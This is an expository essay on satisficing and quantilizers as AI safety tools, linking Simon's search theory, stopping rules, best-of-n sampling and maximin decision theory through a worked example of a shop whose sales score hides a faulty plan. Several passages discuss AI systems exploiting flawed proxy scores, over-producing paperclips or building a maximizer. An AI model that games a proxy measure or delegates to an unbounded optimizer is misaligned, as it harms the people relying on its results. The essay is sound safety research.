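The participants were students at New York University, who chose among 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money. Each amount appeared as a string of three or seven additions and subtractions, written out in words, so working out its value took effort. In the ordinary version of the task, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They failed to choose the largest amount almost 38% of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 per round, or 17% of what they could have had. In the hardest rounds, with 40 options of seven operations each, they failed to choose it 65%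 of the time.

Another 76 students did a version in which they could change their selection at any point during two minutes. A computer picked a random moment, which the students learned only afterwards, and they were paid for their selection at that moment. They therefore had an incentive to always keep the best amount found so far selected.

The students mostly switched from smaller amounts to larger ones, as people would if they worked out one option fully before going on to the next. Caplin and colleagues classed 68 of the 76 as searching in this way. They then estimated the amount at which these students stopped looking, which economists call a reservation level:

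| Number of options | Stopping level, three operations | Stopping level, seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A fixed level for each type of round correctly described about 86% of decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple, and about 78% when they were complicated. Arbitrary stopping would have scored 50%. A fixed time limit explained the decisions poorly, because students who found a large amount early also stopped early.

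These results fit Simon's account. Caplin and colleagues also checked whether they fit an account in which people weigh the effort of each further look against the expected gain. On that account, the best stopping level in the ordinary task doesn't depend on the number of options. In the two-minute version, it should fall as time passes, because later selections are less and less likely to count. The students' levels rose with the number of options and showed no sign of falling over time. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students may have been using a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings, as Simon had proposed.

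The fit was far from perfect, and a few students followed the estimated levels very badly. The experiment also tested only when people stop searching. Students received the amount shown on the screen, so a high-scoring option couldn't conceal a loss. A satisficer's result also depends on the order of the search. About half the students in the two-minute version tended to search from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they did worse when the best amount was near the bottom.

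### Several goals without a total

Money was the only goal in that experiment. In one of Simon's examples, someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, and may have no common unit for them. Simon's rule was to set an aspiration level for each goal and accept an option that meets every level.

The economist Reinhard Selten, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize for work on game theory, developed this into aspiration adaptation theory, which he began with Heinz Sauermann in 1962. Each goal has a ladder of possible levels. The decision maker doesn't need an exchange rate between goals, only a view about which goal it is most urgent to raise from the current position and which to give ground on first. The procedure then goes like this:

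1. If no available option meets all the current levels, lower the goal chosen for retreat by one step.
2. If some option does meet them, raise the most urgent goal that can go up a step without ruling out every option.
3. When no goal can go up any further, take an option that meets the final levels.

Suppose the shop's owner cares about recorded sales and the percentage of orders that customers don't cancel. The owner first asks for 30 points of sales and 95% of orders kept, but no plan offers both. The owner then chooses to lower the sales goal to 20 points, and several plans meet both goals. Raising the order goal to 100% would rule out every plan, and the owner already knows that 30 points is too much to ask, so the procedure stops. The owner never decides how many points of sales a cancelled order is worth.

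The faulty plan is ruled out because it depends on cancelled orders, but this works only if the owner thought to include cancellations, as this one did. The theory offers no protection against a hidden harm that no aspiration level covers.

If recorded sales are the only goal, the same procedure leads to the faulty plan. The owner starts at 20 points and finds that 30 is possible, then 40, and so on up to 100, because the faulty plan meets every level. With a single goal and a complete list of options, aspiration adaptation gives the same result as maximizing, to within one increment in the aspiration level.

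### The shop and the paperclip objection

If the shop's aspiration level stays fixed at 20, a hundred plans qualify, including the faulty one, and a satisficer may take any of them. A system that draws evenly from the hundred is the 0.1-quantilizer, which has a guaranteed value of 11.7. That value is −900 for always taking the faulty plan, as the maximizer does, and −980 for always taking one particular 20-point plan. All three policies are satisficing, so the aspiration level ensures a proxy score of at least 20 but sets no useful limit on the hidden cost.

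AI researchers have made the same objection with more dramatic examples. Suppose someone asks a system for 1,234,567 paperclips, and any plan that yields at least that many is good enough. The first plan the system generates may be to make as many paperclips as possible, since that is simpler than a plan tailored to the number and works for any target the system could reach. The system accepts the plan because it meets the threshold, and the rule has no penalty for overshooting, even by a trillion. A satisficer might also build a maximizer as the easiest way to meet its target.

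In Simon's defence, he was writing about limited search, and a limited searcher rarely finds extreme options. Someone who reads the shop's plans in random order will look at about ten before finding one that scores 20, and there is only a 1% chance that the faulty plan will be the first to qualify. A short proof shows that this kind of random search gives the same probabilities as quantilizing. A chess player who examines fewer than 100 lines out of 10²⁴ is unlikely to find many strange ones. Simon was also largely describing how people already decide, in situations such as selling a house, where an unusually good offer poses no danger. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he complained that respected economists, among them Milton Friedman, had placed such descriptive work outside economics.

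This seems to me a matter of what the defence is meant to defend.

Stopping at the first option that meets the aspiration level works for Simon's theory of how people choose. It works for an AI system only if the system also comes across its options in something like random order, which satisficing doesn't require. Simon said of his chess player that there was "no theory that predicts the order in which alternatives will be examined". If one of 100 acceptable plans is faulty but looks the most promising, a planning program that generates its most promising ideas first will reach that plan before the other 99.

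Moving aspiration levels make this worse as search gets easier. If the shop's level rises to 30, someone reading the plans in random order needs to look at about 91 on average, and has a 10% chance of choosing the faulty one. At 40, only the faulty plan qualifies, and finding it takes about 500 plans on average. A person would probably give up and lower the level before then. A fast computer could read all 1,000 plans in an instant, so on Simon's principle that levels rise when searching is easy, its level would keep rising. A 0.1-quantilizer takes the faulty plan 1% of the time, however quickly it reads the list.

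### Is it rational to take less than the best?

Simon's chooser settles for less than the best because searching further takes too much time or effort, or is impossible. Philosophers have argued about an odder case, in which the chooser knows which option is best and could take it without giving anything up, but turns it down.

Michael Slote defended such choices in the 1980s, most fully in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). One of his examples is a person at work in the afternoon who would enjoy a snack, has one within easy reach, and declines it. The person isn't dieting or worried about spoiling dinner, and feels fine without it. Slote thought this moderation could be rational, even though the person admits that having the snack would be better.

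Michael Byron disagreed in *Satisficing and Optimality* (1998). He accepted that people often do well to settle for good enough in small matters, since agonizing over every snack makes life worse. But he argued that someone who settles for this reason is still optimizing at a higher level, because settling is a means of doing as well as possible overall. If there is no larger aim and no cost to avoid, judging one option better already gives the chooser a reason to take it, and that reason still holds even if the other option is good enough.

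The two sides disagree about whether a further benefit always gives a person some reason to want it. Byron's side has the simpler account of what "better" means. Slote's side has the advantage of describing people whom most of us wouldn't call irrational, although it is hard to rule out an unstated reason, such as a dislike of feeling greedy.

An owner who passes over the 100-point plan because its score looks suspicious doubts that the plan is really better, so this is not the case Slote describes. Byron could approve of that choice without conceding anything. Byron could also approve of a quantilizer with a known budget, which by Byron's standard is an optimizer with a cautious objective. An owner with the temperament Slote describes might turn down the 100-point plan even if every point were real, and then take the same comfortable 20-point plan each season, though that plan might carry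 the entire hidden cost of 1,000.

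## Search that stops at the first acceptable option

A satisficer that looks through its options at random and takes the first acceptable one has the same guarantee, on average, as a quantilizer.

Suppose the shop's system draws one plan at a time from the base distribution γ, puts it back before drawing again, and takes the first plan that scores at least s. Let q be the probability that a single draw scores at least s. To take a particular acceptable action a on the third draw, the system has to draw two unacceptable plans and then a, which has probability (1 − q)² × γ(a). Adding up the first draw, the second, the third and so on gives

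γ(a) × [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …] = γ(a)/q.

Actions that score below s have probability zero. These are the probabilities of a q-quantilizer, so this satisficer is a q-quantilizer.

With an aspiration level of 20, q is 0.1 and the search takes 1/q = 10 draws on average, but its length varies a lot. About 35% of searches find nothing acceptable in the first ten draws, and about 1% take more than 44.

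The shop's scores take only five values, so aspiration levels alone can produce only five values of q. The system can produce the values in between by accepting plans with a certain score only some of the time. To act as a 0.05-quantilizer, it accepts every plan that scores 30 or more, and accepts a 20-point plan with probability 4/9 each time it draws one.

Statisticians call this procedure rejection sampling. It draws from one distribution and discards some of the draws so that the rest follow another. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives the standard condition for an exact match. A parameter M must be at least as large as the highest ratio of an outcome's probability under the target distribution to its probability under the original. For a quantilizer, that ratio is 1/q. A smaller M requires fewer draws, but the accepted samples no longer follow the target exactly.

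### The risk grows with the number of draws

The search at level 20 makes ten draws on average and has a cost multiplier of ten. A similar limit applies to every rule that selects from random draws. Suppose a system draws from γ until it decides to stop, then takes any one of the options it has drawn, for any reason. Its expected hidden cost is at most

expected number of draws × expected hidden cost of one draw.

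The proof starts from the fact that hidden costs are never negative, so the option the system takes can't cost more than all the options it has drawn combined. By Wald's identity, the expected total cost of the drawn options is the average cost of a draw from γ multiplied by the expected number of draws. Whether there is a fifth draw, for example, depends only on the first four, so if it happens, its expected cost is still the average under γ. It therefore adds that average multiplied by the probability that the search reaches it. Summing these probabilities over all possible draws gives the expected number of draws.

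Goc and Flamich (2024), in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*, proved the equivalent limit on probabilities while working on data compression. In their problem, a sender and a receiver share a long list of random draws. The sender picks an entry so that the chosen entries follow a target distribution, then transmits only its position, which the receiver looks up. Goc and Flamich showed that the average number of entries the sender has to examine is at least the largest ratio of an outcome's probability under the target distribution to its probability in a single draw. This limits the speed of compression, and it also means that an AI system selecting from an average of ten draws from γ can't make any action more than ten times as likely as γ does. One of their theorems covers a sender who goes back to an earlier entry, so the limit holds even if the system can take any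 option it has seen.

The limit on expected hidden cost holds even if the selection rule can't be trusted. Suppose a saboteur looks at ten of the shop's plans and picks the worst. If one plan carries the entire hidden cost of 1,000, the saboteur has a 0.995% chance of drawing it, so the expected hidden cost is 9.95, just below the limit of ten.

The limit also shows that stopping at an aspiration level uses the draws efficiently. Every rule that makes ten draws on average stays within the caps of a 0.1-quantilizer, and the 0.1-quantilizer has the highest expected score of all rules within those caps. So no rule that makes ten draws on average can have a higher expected score than the 21.7 points that the search at level 20 achieves.

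This helps with the worry that a satisficer might meet its target by building a maximizer. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if that action is very unlikely under γ. The same answer works for a satisficer that searches at random. If delegation has a probability of one in a million under γ, a search that takes ten draws on average will delegate with a probability of at most one in 100,000.

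### When to stop searching

Since the middle of the last century, economists have studied how long people should search, usually with shoppers, workers or house sellers in mind. Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, considered a buyer who gets prices from a certain number of sellers and buys from the cheapest. If half the sellers charge $2 and half charge $3, a buyer who gets one quote pays $2.50 on average. With two quotes, the lower averages $2.25, and with three, the lowest averages about $2.13. Each extra quote saves less than the one before, so the buyer should keep adding quotes until the expected saving no longer covers the cost of getting another.

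Stigler reported the prices that 27 Chicago Chevrolet dealers quoted for the same model in February 1959. The quotes averaged $2,436, with a standard deviation of $42. If prices follow a bell curve, a second quote lowers the expected lowest price by about $24, a third by another $12, and a tenth by only $2. A buyer who values the time spent at each dealer at $5 should therefore visit five.

This buyer chooses the number of dealers in advance and goes on to the other four even if the first offers an exceptional price. Stigler (1984) acknowledged that he had chosen a fixed sample over sequential analysis, in which the searcher decides after each offer whether to continue. He said that most later economists preferred the sequential approach.

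Simon had already worked out a sequential rule in the appendix to the 1955 paper. A house seller sets an acceptance price each day and sells to the highest bidder if the bid is above that price. The best acceptance price on any day equals the price the seller can expect to get by not selling that day and setting the best acceptance prices afterwards. If the house is certain to sell on some last day, the seller can calculate these prices by working backwards from that day.

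For example, suppose the best bid each day is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and the seller must sell the house by the third day. On the third day the seller has to take the best bid, which averages $15,000, so the acceptance price on the second day is $15,000. A seller who follows this rule can expect $16,000 at the start of the second day, so the acceptance price on the first day is $16,000, and only an $18,000 bid meets it.

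Simon expected a seller who doesn't know the odds of future bids to start with a high price, see what people offer, and adjust. In that account, the aspiration level is a rough estimate of what further search is worth.

McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, replaced the deadline with a cost. A worker looks for a job by drawing independent wage offers from a known distribution, each of which costs c to obtain. The best policy is to accept the first offer above a critical value ε, which solves

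c = E[(x − ε)⁺],

where x is the next offer and (x − ε)⁺ is the amount by which it exceeds ε, or zero if it doesn't. The worker should keep looking as long as the expected improvement from one more offer is worth more than its cost. The critical value also equals the expected wage minus the expected total cost of searching. A worker who accepted less than that would do better to continue, and one who turned down more would do better to stop.

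McMillan and Rothschild (1994), in *Search*, add that a worker like this gains nothing from being able to return to an earlier offer. The critical value never changes, so an offer that was too low when it was made stays too low. But the house seller's acceptance price falls as the deadline approaches, so on the last day the seller might gladly accept a $15,000 bid rejected on the first.

### A charge for every draw

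McCall's equation also solves the problem of choosing q. If a satisficer searches at level s and each draw costs k points, its expected net return is the average score of an acceptable option minus k/q. This is exactly the guaranteed value of a q-quantilizer with a hidden-cost budget of k. Choosing the best q is therefore the same problem as deciding when to stop searching at a price of k per draw, and the best level solves

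k = E[(U − s)⁺].

In the shop, for a level between 10 and 20, the right-hand side is

0.09 × (20 − s) + 0.009 × (30 − s) + 0.001 × (100 − s) = 2.17 − 0.1s.

Setting this equal to a budget of 1 gives s = 11.7. That is also the guaranteed value of the 0.1-quantilizer, since the best stopping level equals the net value of the search. No plan scores between 10 and 20, so a search with a stopping level of 11.7 accepts the same 100 plans as one with a stopping level of 20.

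This notional charge represents how much each further draw raises the chance that the system ends up with a harmful option, assuming the hidden harms are arranged in the worst possible way.

The two theories also give the same condition for not starting a search. McCall used the model to explain discouraged workers, who leave the labour market because finding an offer costs too much compared with what they get by staying out. If doing nothing is worth zero, the shop's system should not start searching if the charge exceeds 6.17, which is the average score of a single draw and also the budget at which Taylor's agent stops acting.

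The computing that the search actually uses can be added to the charge. If drawing and scoring a plan uses half a point's worth of computing, the total charge is 1.5 points per draw. The best level then falls to 9.34, so the system should accept the first plan that scores at least 10, which takes two draws on average.

A satisficer that counts only the cost of computing, at half a point per draw, would set its level at 16.7 and accept the usual 100 plans. If that cost fell to 0.05 points, the level would rise to 50, and the satisficer would search through about 1,000 draws to find the faulty plan. With the hidden-cost charge included, the same fall would reduce the total only from 1.5 to 1.05 points per draw, and the level would be 11.2. The system would then never go beyond the top tenth of the list, however fast its computer.

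The charge has to be large enough to cover the faults in the score. According to McMillan and Rothschild, searchers should be choosier when the offers are more spread out, and a fault that inflates one score spreads them out. If the shop's faulty plan scored 1,000 instead of 100, the best level with a budget of 1 would rise from 11.7 to 27, and the system would take the faulty plan 10% of the time. The guarantee would still hold, because the system would get a real 30 points the other 90% of the time, for an average of 27. But if one plan in 1,000 had 2,000 false points, the average hidden cost would be at least 2. If the owner still assumed a budget of 1, the level would be 1,000, and the system would take the faulty plan every time. It would make no real sales, despite a supposed guarantee of 1,000 points.

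### Best-of-n and stopping early

Best-of-n works like Stigler's fixed sample, except that it keeps the highest score instead of the lowest price. If a single draw scores x or less with probability F(x), all n draws do so with probability F(x)ⁿ. In the shop, 90% of plans score 10 points or less, so best-of-10 picks one of those plans with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

A search at level 20 avoids those results by continuing until it finds something better. The draws it saves when it finds an acceptable plan early offset the extra draws in longer searches. The table compares the two rules with a third, which stops at the first plan that scores 20 or, if none does within ten draws, takes the best of the ten.

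| | Best-of-10 | Search at level 20 | Search at level 20, at most ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 0 or 10 points | 34.9% | 0% | 34.9% |
| Chance of 20 points | 55.6% | 90% | 58.6% |
| Chance of 30 points | 8.6% | 9% | 5.9% |
| Chance of the faulty plan | 1.0% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Average number of draws | 10 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Expected proxy score | 18.2 | 21.7 | 17.6 |
| Worst expected hidden cost | 10.0 | 10 | 6.5 |
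| Guaranteed value | 8.2 | 11.7 | 11.1 |

Best-of-10 takes the faulty plan almost as often as the 0.1-quantilizer does, and scores lower. Matching the quantilizer's 21.7 points would require best-of-19, which would guarantee only 2.9. The best n for the shop is five, which guarantees about 9.6.

Best-of-10 and the 0.1-quantilizer spread their risk differently. On a long list without ties, best-of-10 makes the very top action about ten times as likely as γ does, an action at the 90th percentile about 3.9 times as likely, and one at the median about 0.02 times as likely. The 0.1-quantilizer makes every action in the top tenth ten times as likely. Best-of-10 therefore raises risk by the full factor of ten only at the very top, where a fault in the score is most likely to show up.

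Best-of-n does have practical advantages. Its designers don't need to know which score marks the top tenth, and a computer can make all the draws at once. The number of draws is also fixed, so a bad estimate of the list can't prolong the search. McCall showed that workers who overestimate the wages on offer hold out for too much and stay unemployed longer than they expect. For the shop, a longer search also increases the possible hidden cost.

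Suppose competitors copy the shop's good plans, so that the 99 honest plans that used to score 20 or 30 now score 10. A system that still requires a score of at least 20 will make 1,000 draws on average and always take the faulty plan. If it is limited to ten draws, it will take that plan only about 1% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks the new list would also take it 1% of the time, because it still draws from the top 10% of plans. The capped search therefore seems a good compromise for an owner who is unsure of the scores, because it gives up only 0.6 points of guaranteed value on the original list.

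*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies sequential search to language models. It treats each response as a box that has a fee to open and contains a reward, as in Martin Weitzman's "Pandora's Box" problem from the 1970s. When the boxes are identical, the best threshold solves the same equation as McCall's.

Because one prompt's rewards may all be far higher than another's, the system compares each response's reward with the 99th percentile of rewards for that prompt. Nobody knows the distribution of rewards for a new prompt, so the system estimates this threshold from the responses so far, deliberately errs on the high side, and stops when the best response exceeds the estimate. On two standard collections of prompts, it matched the rewards of best-of-n with 15–35% fewer responses on average.

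Kalayci and colleagues wanted to save computing, and their cost per response doesn't include harms that the reward misses. The bound based on the number of draws still applies. If the hidden-cost budget is the same for every prompt, generating 15–35% fewer responses lowers the limit on expected hidden cost by the same percentage.

### Settling for the top few percent to save computing

Control engineers also accept designs that fall short of the best, because finding the best one can be impractical. Factories and communications networks are often too complicated for a formula to give the best design, so engineers simulate designs one at a time. Each simulation takes time and gives a noisy result, and there may be more designs than any computer could try.

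In 1992, Ho, Sreenivas and Vakili proposed ordinal optimization, which looks for a design in the top few percent instead of the best one. Ho states the principle behind it in *Overview of ordinal optimization* (1994): an intractable problem can become tractable if the solution doesn't have to be optimal.

The number of random designs an engineer needs to try doesn't depend on how many designs are possible. A random design is outside the top 1% with probability 0.99, so n independent random designs are all outside it with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 1% at n = 459. An engineer who tries 459 random designs is therefore 99% sure of having at least one from the top 1%, whether there are 10,000 possible designs or a trillion. For the same confidence of having one from the top 10%, 44 designs are enough.

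"Ordinal" refers to ranking, which is often easier than measurement. Suppose two factory layouts produce 100 and 102 units an hour, and each simulation run has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. One run of each ranks the better layout first about 76% of the time, and averaging ten runs of each does so about 99% of the time. Estimating either layout's output with a standard error of 0.1 would take 400 runs, most of which an engineer who only needs a good layout can skip.

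A 0.01-quantilizer also looks for the top 1%, but it picks from that group at random rather than taking the best option it finds. An engineer who simulates 459 designs and picks the best is using best-of-459. In the shop, this rule would choose the faulty plan about 37% of the time. Stopping at the first plan in the top 1% would choose it 10% of the time and take an average of 100 draws.

For the engineer, doing better than the top 1% is a bonus, as long as the simulation measures what the factory needs. The engineer mainly worries about random error, which more runs will reduce. But more runs won't reveal a drawback that the simulation leaves out, and searching more designs makes it more likely that one will score well because of the omission. Aiming for the top few percent therefore limits hidden drawbacks only if the engineer also limits how many designs the final one is chosen from.

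### Planners that build their options

Satisficing no longer matches quantilizing if the options aren't draws from γ. Suppose a planning program draws 100 of the shop's plans and presents the highest-scoring one as its first suggestion. That plan almost certainly scores at least 20, so a satisficer takes it and stops. The satisficer has examined only one option, but its chance of taking the faulty plan is 9.5%, about 95 times the base probability. The number of draws used in the bound has to include those made inside the planner.

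A version of the bound still holds if the planner stays reasonably close to γ. If each new option is at most m times as likely as under γ, regardless of the options before it, the cost multiplier is at most m times the expected number of options. The proof is the same, except that the expected cost of each draw can be up to m times the average under γ. But for many planners, m is too large for the bound to be useful. A common method starts with a random plan and keeps changing it in whatever way raises its score. If every series of improvements in the shop leads to the faulty plan, the program's first finished suggestion will always be that plan, and m is 1,000. Setting a modest aspiration level for the finished suggestions does not prevent this.

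The same problem affects the defence of satisficing that relies on how little a person searches. Simon's chess player does not pick lines of play at random from all legal play, so the number of lines examined is, on its own, weak evidence of how strange the chosen move could be. The small number is reassuring if γ describes the moves that people normally think of, because the player is then drawing from something close to γ. A program that generates moves in its own way may not be drawing from a distribution close to γ.

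Some language models could skip the search. A comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a model trained on examples labelled with their scores can be asked directly for an output in the top 5%. If the model has learned the distribution correctly, it acts as a 0.05-quantilizer and needs only one draw. Its cost multiplier is still 20, because the output is selected from the top 5% through training instead of search.

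The same comment suggests feeding the model's outputs back into its training, so that the threshold for a top score rises over time. This would also change the base distribution. If the shop's model learned to draw from the top tenth of the plans, and then from the top tenth of its own outputs, it would be choosing among the ten highest-scoring plans on the original list. Each round would look like a 0.1-quantilizer, but the guaranteed value would fall from 11.7 to −63.

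## Maximin choice and ambiguity aversion

The quantilizer's guarantee assumes the worst possible arrangement of hidden harms. Statisticians have made similar assumptions since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald developed a general theory of making decisions from data. He presented it in a 1945 paper and a 1950 book, *Statistical Decision Functions*.

In Wald's theory, a rule turns data into a decision, and the probabilities of the data depend on an unknown state of the world. A rule's risk in a given state is its expected loss there. A statistician who knows how probable each state is can pick the rule with the lowest average risk. Otherwise, Wald proposed the minimax rule, the one whose highest risk across states is as low as possible. With payoffs in place of losses, this becomes maximin. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes Wald's view that this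 is generally "a reasonable solution of the decision problem" when the experimenter has no probabilities for the states.

Suppose a factory tests 100 parts from a very large batch to estimate the share that are defective, and its loss is the square of the error. The obvious estimate is the share of defective parts in the sample. Its typical error (the root mean square) is largest when half the batch is defective, at 5 percentage points. The minimax estimate adds 5 to the number of defective parts and divides by 110, which gives a typical error of about 4.5 points whatever the true rate. But if the true rate is 2%, the obvious estimate is typically off by only 1.4 points, compared with 4.5 for the minimax estimate. A factory that knows its defect rate is never near half would therefore do better with the obvious estimate.

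### A set of probabilities

Economists came to maximin partly through a puzzle about bets. In the puzzle, two urns each hold 100 balls, all black or red. Urn A has 50 of each colour, while the proportions in urn B are unknown. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on urn A than urn B.

No probability for urn B fits these choices. Someone who prefers urn A when betting on black must think black has less than a 50% chance in urn B. The same goes for red, but the two chances have to add up to 100%. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that such choices are deliberate and orderly, even though they break the statistician Leonard Savage's rules for rational choice. Economists now call this pattern ambiguity aversion.

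Gilboa and Schmeidler explain it by supposing that people have too little information about urn B to settle on one probability. They consider a set C of possible probability distributions, called priors, and value each option f by its lowest expected utility:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

If the share of black balls in urn B ranges from 40% to 60% across the priors, a bet on either colour from that urn is worth $40 at worst, while the same bet on urn A is worth $50.

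Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this formula from conditions on people's preferences. Three of the conditions are routine. People can rank all their options consistently, their rankings don't jump when probabilities change slightly, and they never prefer an option that is worse in every state. The other two are more distinctive:

- **Certainty independence:** someone who prefers f to g also prefers a lottery between f and a fixed prize to the same lottery between g and that prize.
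- **Uncertainty aversion:** someone who is indifferent between f and g finds any mixture of them at least as good as either.

Standard theory uses a stronger version of certainty independence, which allows any third option in place of the fixed prize. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this ignores hedging. Bets on black and on red in urn B are each uncertain, but an even mixture of the two wins half the time whatever the urn contains. They prove that a person's preferences meet all five conditions exactly when the formula holds for some utility function and some set of priors.

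Wald's rule is the special case in which the set contains every possible distribution over the states. Smaller sets allow riskier choices. Suppose the shop's owner worries only that the 100-point plan has a hidden cost of 1,000, and thinks the probability of this is between 1% and 5%. The plan's lowest expected value is then 100 − 50 = 50, so the owner chooses it over a 30-point plan. If the upper bound were 15%, the lowest expected value would be −50, and the owner would choose the 30-point plan.

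### The quantilizer as a maximin strategy

To put the quantilizer in these terms, let each state of the world be one possible hidden-cost function c. The admissible states are those in which no cost is negative and the average under γ is at most k. A rule that takes action a with probability p(a) has the value

Σ p(a) × (U(a) − c(a))

in state c. The maximin rule has the highest minimum value over all admissible states. Taylor's second post solved this problem, so a quantilizer with the best q is a maximin strategy in Wald's sense. It also maximizes Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula if the set of priors contains every distribution over admissible cost functions. Averaging several admissible cost functions gives another admissible one, so allowing the opponent to randomize makes the worst case no worse.

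In the shop, the opponent's best strategy is to put a hidden cost of 88.3 on the 100-point plan, 18.3 on each 30-point plan and 8.3 on each 20-point plan. These costs add up to 88.3 + 164.7 + 747 = 1,000, the whole budget, and leave every plan with a true value of 11.7 or less, so no rule can guarantee more than that.

An owner who expected those costs could maximize expected value by choosing any of the top 100 plans or drawing one of them at random. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) cites a general result, based on a theorem of Wald's, that fits this example. If people can randomize and stick to the outcome, somebody with ordinary probabilities could also make any choice that the usual models of ambiguity aversion allow. A quantilizer therefore behaves like an expected-value maximizer with pessimistic beliefs, including the belief that about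 88% of the top plan's score is false.

Taylor's problem differs from Wald's in what is unknown. Wald's statistician knows how bad each mistake would be but is unsure of a fact, such as the defect rate. A quantilizer's designers may know what an action will do but be unsure how much it matters. The mathematics is the same, but different kinds of evidence would help. The statistician can learn the defect rate by testing more parts, but the designers can't learn how much a customer minds a cancellation by counting orders. The distinction isn't always sharp, since the number of cancelled orders is also a fact, which the shop's owner could look up.

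To limit the worst case, Gilboa and Schmeidler restrict the probabilities of states, while Taylor restricts an average over the system's own possible actions, weighted by γ, which has no counterpart in Ellsberg's urns.

### Why randomizing helps

Without randomizing, the shop's best guarantee is −900, from always taking the 100-point plan. Tossing a coin between two 20-point plans raises the guarantee to 20 − 500 = −480, because the opponent has only 1,000 of hidden cost to put on one plan or split between them. With n such plans, the guarantee is 20 − 1,000/n, which is zero with 50 plans and 8.9 with all 90. Adding the ten higher-scoring plans raises it to 11.7. Most of the improvement comes from randomizing, since a draw from the whole list that ignores the scores guarantees 5.17.

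Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, give a similar example, the rainbow urn game. An urn contains balls of K colours in unknown proportions. A player names a colour, loses $1 if the next ball drawn has that colour, and otherwise wins $1. If the player settles on one colour, every ball might be that colour, which would make a loss certain. A player who names a colour uniformly at random loses with probability 1/K, whatever is in the urn. With 100 colours, the expected gain is 98 cents.

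They use this game to prove that, for any ambiguity-averse measure of risk that meets a mild continuity condition, there is some problem in which a random choice beats every fixed one. By contrast, someone who knows the probabilities and maximizes expected value never gains by randomizing, because the average value of several options can't exceed the value of the best one.

The gain from randomizing can be substantial in less artificial problems too. In one of their examples, a manager has to choose one of five projects but doesn't know the exact chances of good and bad results. The best single project has a worst-case expected value of $0.50 million. Choosing at random among three of them, with probabilities of 47%, 30% and 23%, raises this to $1.48 million.

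But the gain from randomizing can also be small. *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction* (2020) studies a planner who cuts links in a network to limit what an opponent can move through it. Randomizing improved the planner's worst-case result by an average of 4.67% in test problems with high ambiguity. The shop gains far more because its opponent can put all the harm on a single plan.

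### When the opponent moves

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in 1961 that people can toss a coin to choose their bet on urn B, betting on black if it lands heads and on red if it lands tails. They then have a 50% chance of winning whichever colour is drawn, so they have no reason to prefer urn A.

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, objects that this assumes a particular view of the coin toss. If the bettor imagines each colour of ball in turn, the coin gives an even chance of winning. If the bettor instead imagines each side of the coin, either side leads to an ordinary bet on urn B, with all its uncertainty. The second view makes more sense for someone who thinks the colour of the ball is settled after the toss. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) point out that the standard framework, which Gilboa and Schmeidler also use,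 implicitly assumes that the uncertain event is settled before the coin toss. The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the same order of events.

If the shop's opponent could act after seeing the draw, the 0.1-quantilizer would average 21.7 − 1,000 = −978.3. Randomizing would then be useless, and the best choice would be the 100-point plan, which guarantees −900, or doing nothing if the owner allows that.

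Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, consider a case in between, where nature makes part of its choice before the person moves and part afterwards. Suppose the shop's opponent can hold back a fraction h of the hidden cost until after the draw. The 0.1-quantilizer's guaranteed value becomes

21.7 − 10(1 − h) − 1,000h = 11.7 − 990h.

Holding back 1% of the cost lowers the guarantee to 1.8, and holding back 1.2% eliminates it. Saito's model gives the same formula, where h measures the owner's doubt that randomizing removes the uncertainty. An owner who could also do nothing would have to be almost 99% confident that randomizing removes the uncertainty before choosing to randomize.

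Whether this is a serious problem depends on where the harm comes from. The fault in the shop's sales count is already in the software, so it can't react to the draw. A fraudster who learns which plan the shop has chosen can look for ways to exploit it. But if someone could respond to any plan by causing 1,000 points of harm, the average hidden cost of a plan would be 1,000, and the owner's estimate of k = 1 would be wrong. The owner can include people's reactions when estimating k, but this won't be enough if fraudsters treat an automated system differently from how they treated the people whose past choices the owner used for the estimate.

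### Sticking to the draw

The system must also carry out whatever plan it draws. Suppose it draws a 20-point plan with a worst case of −980 and then applies maximin again to its fixed options. It would switch to the faulty 100-point plan, which has a worst case of −900. Delage and colleagues discuss this kind of inconsistency over time and suggest having a third party carry out the decision, agreeing to a penalty for changing course, or announcing the strategy in advance. Software can have an advantage over a person flipping a coin, because its designers can make it act on the first draw.

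Kuzmics and colleagues tested how people handle ambiguity when they can randomize. Their subjects could bet on white in an urn with 49 white balls and 51 red ones, or on green or yellow in an urn with unknown proportions of each. Tossing a coin to choose between green and yellow wins 50% of the time, so it beats the bet on white. Some subjects could choose the coin toss as an option, and the experimenters carried it out after drawing the balls. Others could only imagine a coin and place the bet themselves. Some in each group first watched two short videos, one about Raiffa's argument and the other about the fact that the chance of winning is unknown once the coin has landed.

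| | Chose white, no videos | Chose white, both videos |
|---|---|---|
| No coin option | 45% | 58% |
| Coin option | 37% | 23% |

Among people who watched both videos, the difference between 58% and 23% is too large to attribute to chance, although Kuzmics and colleagues decided to test it only after seeing the data. The difference suggests that up to about a third of people want the protection of a random choice but don't trust themselves to make one and stick to it. The 23% who still chose white with the coin available are harder to explain, because no standard model of ambiguity aversion allows that choice.

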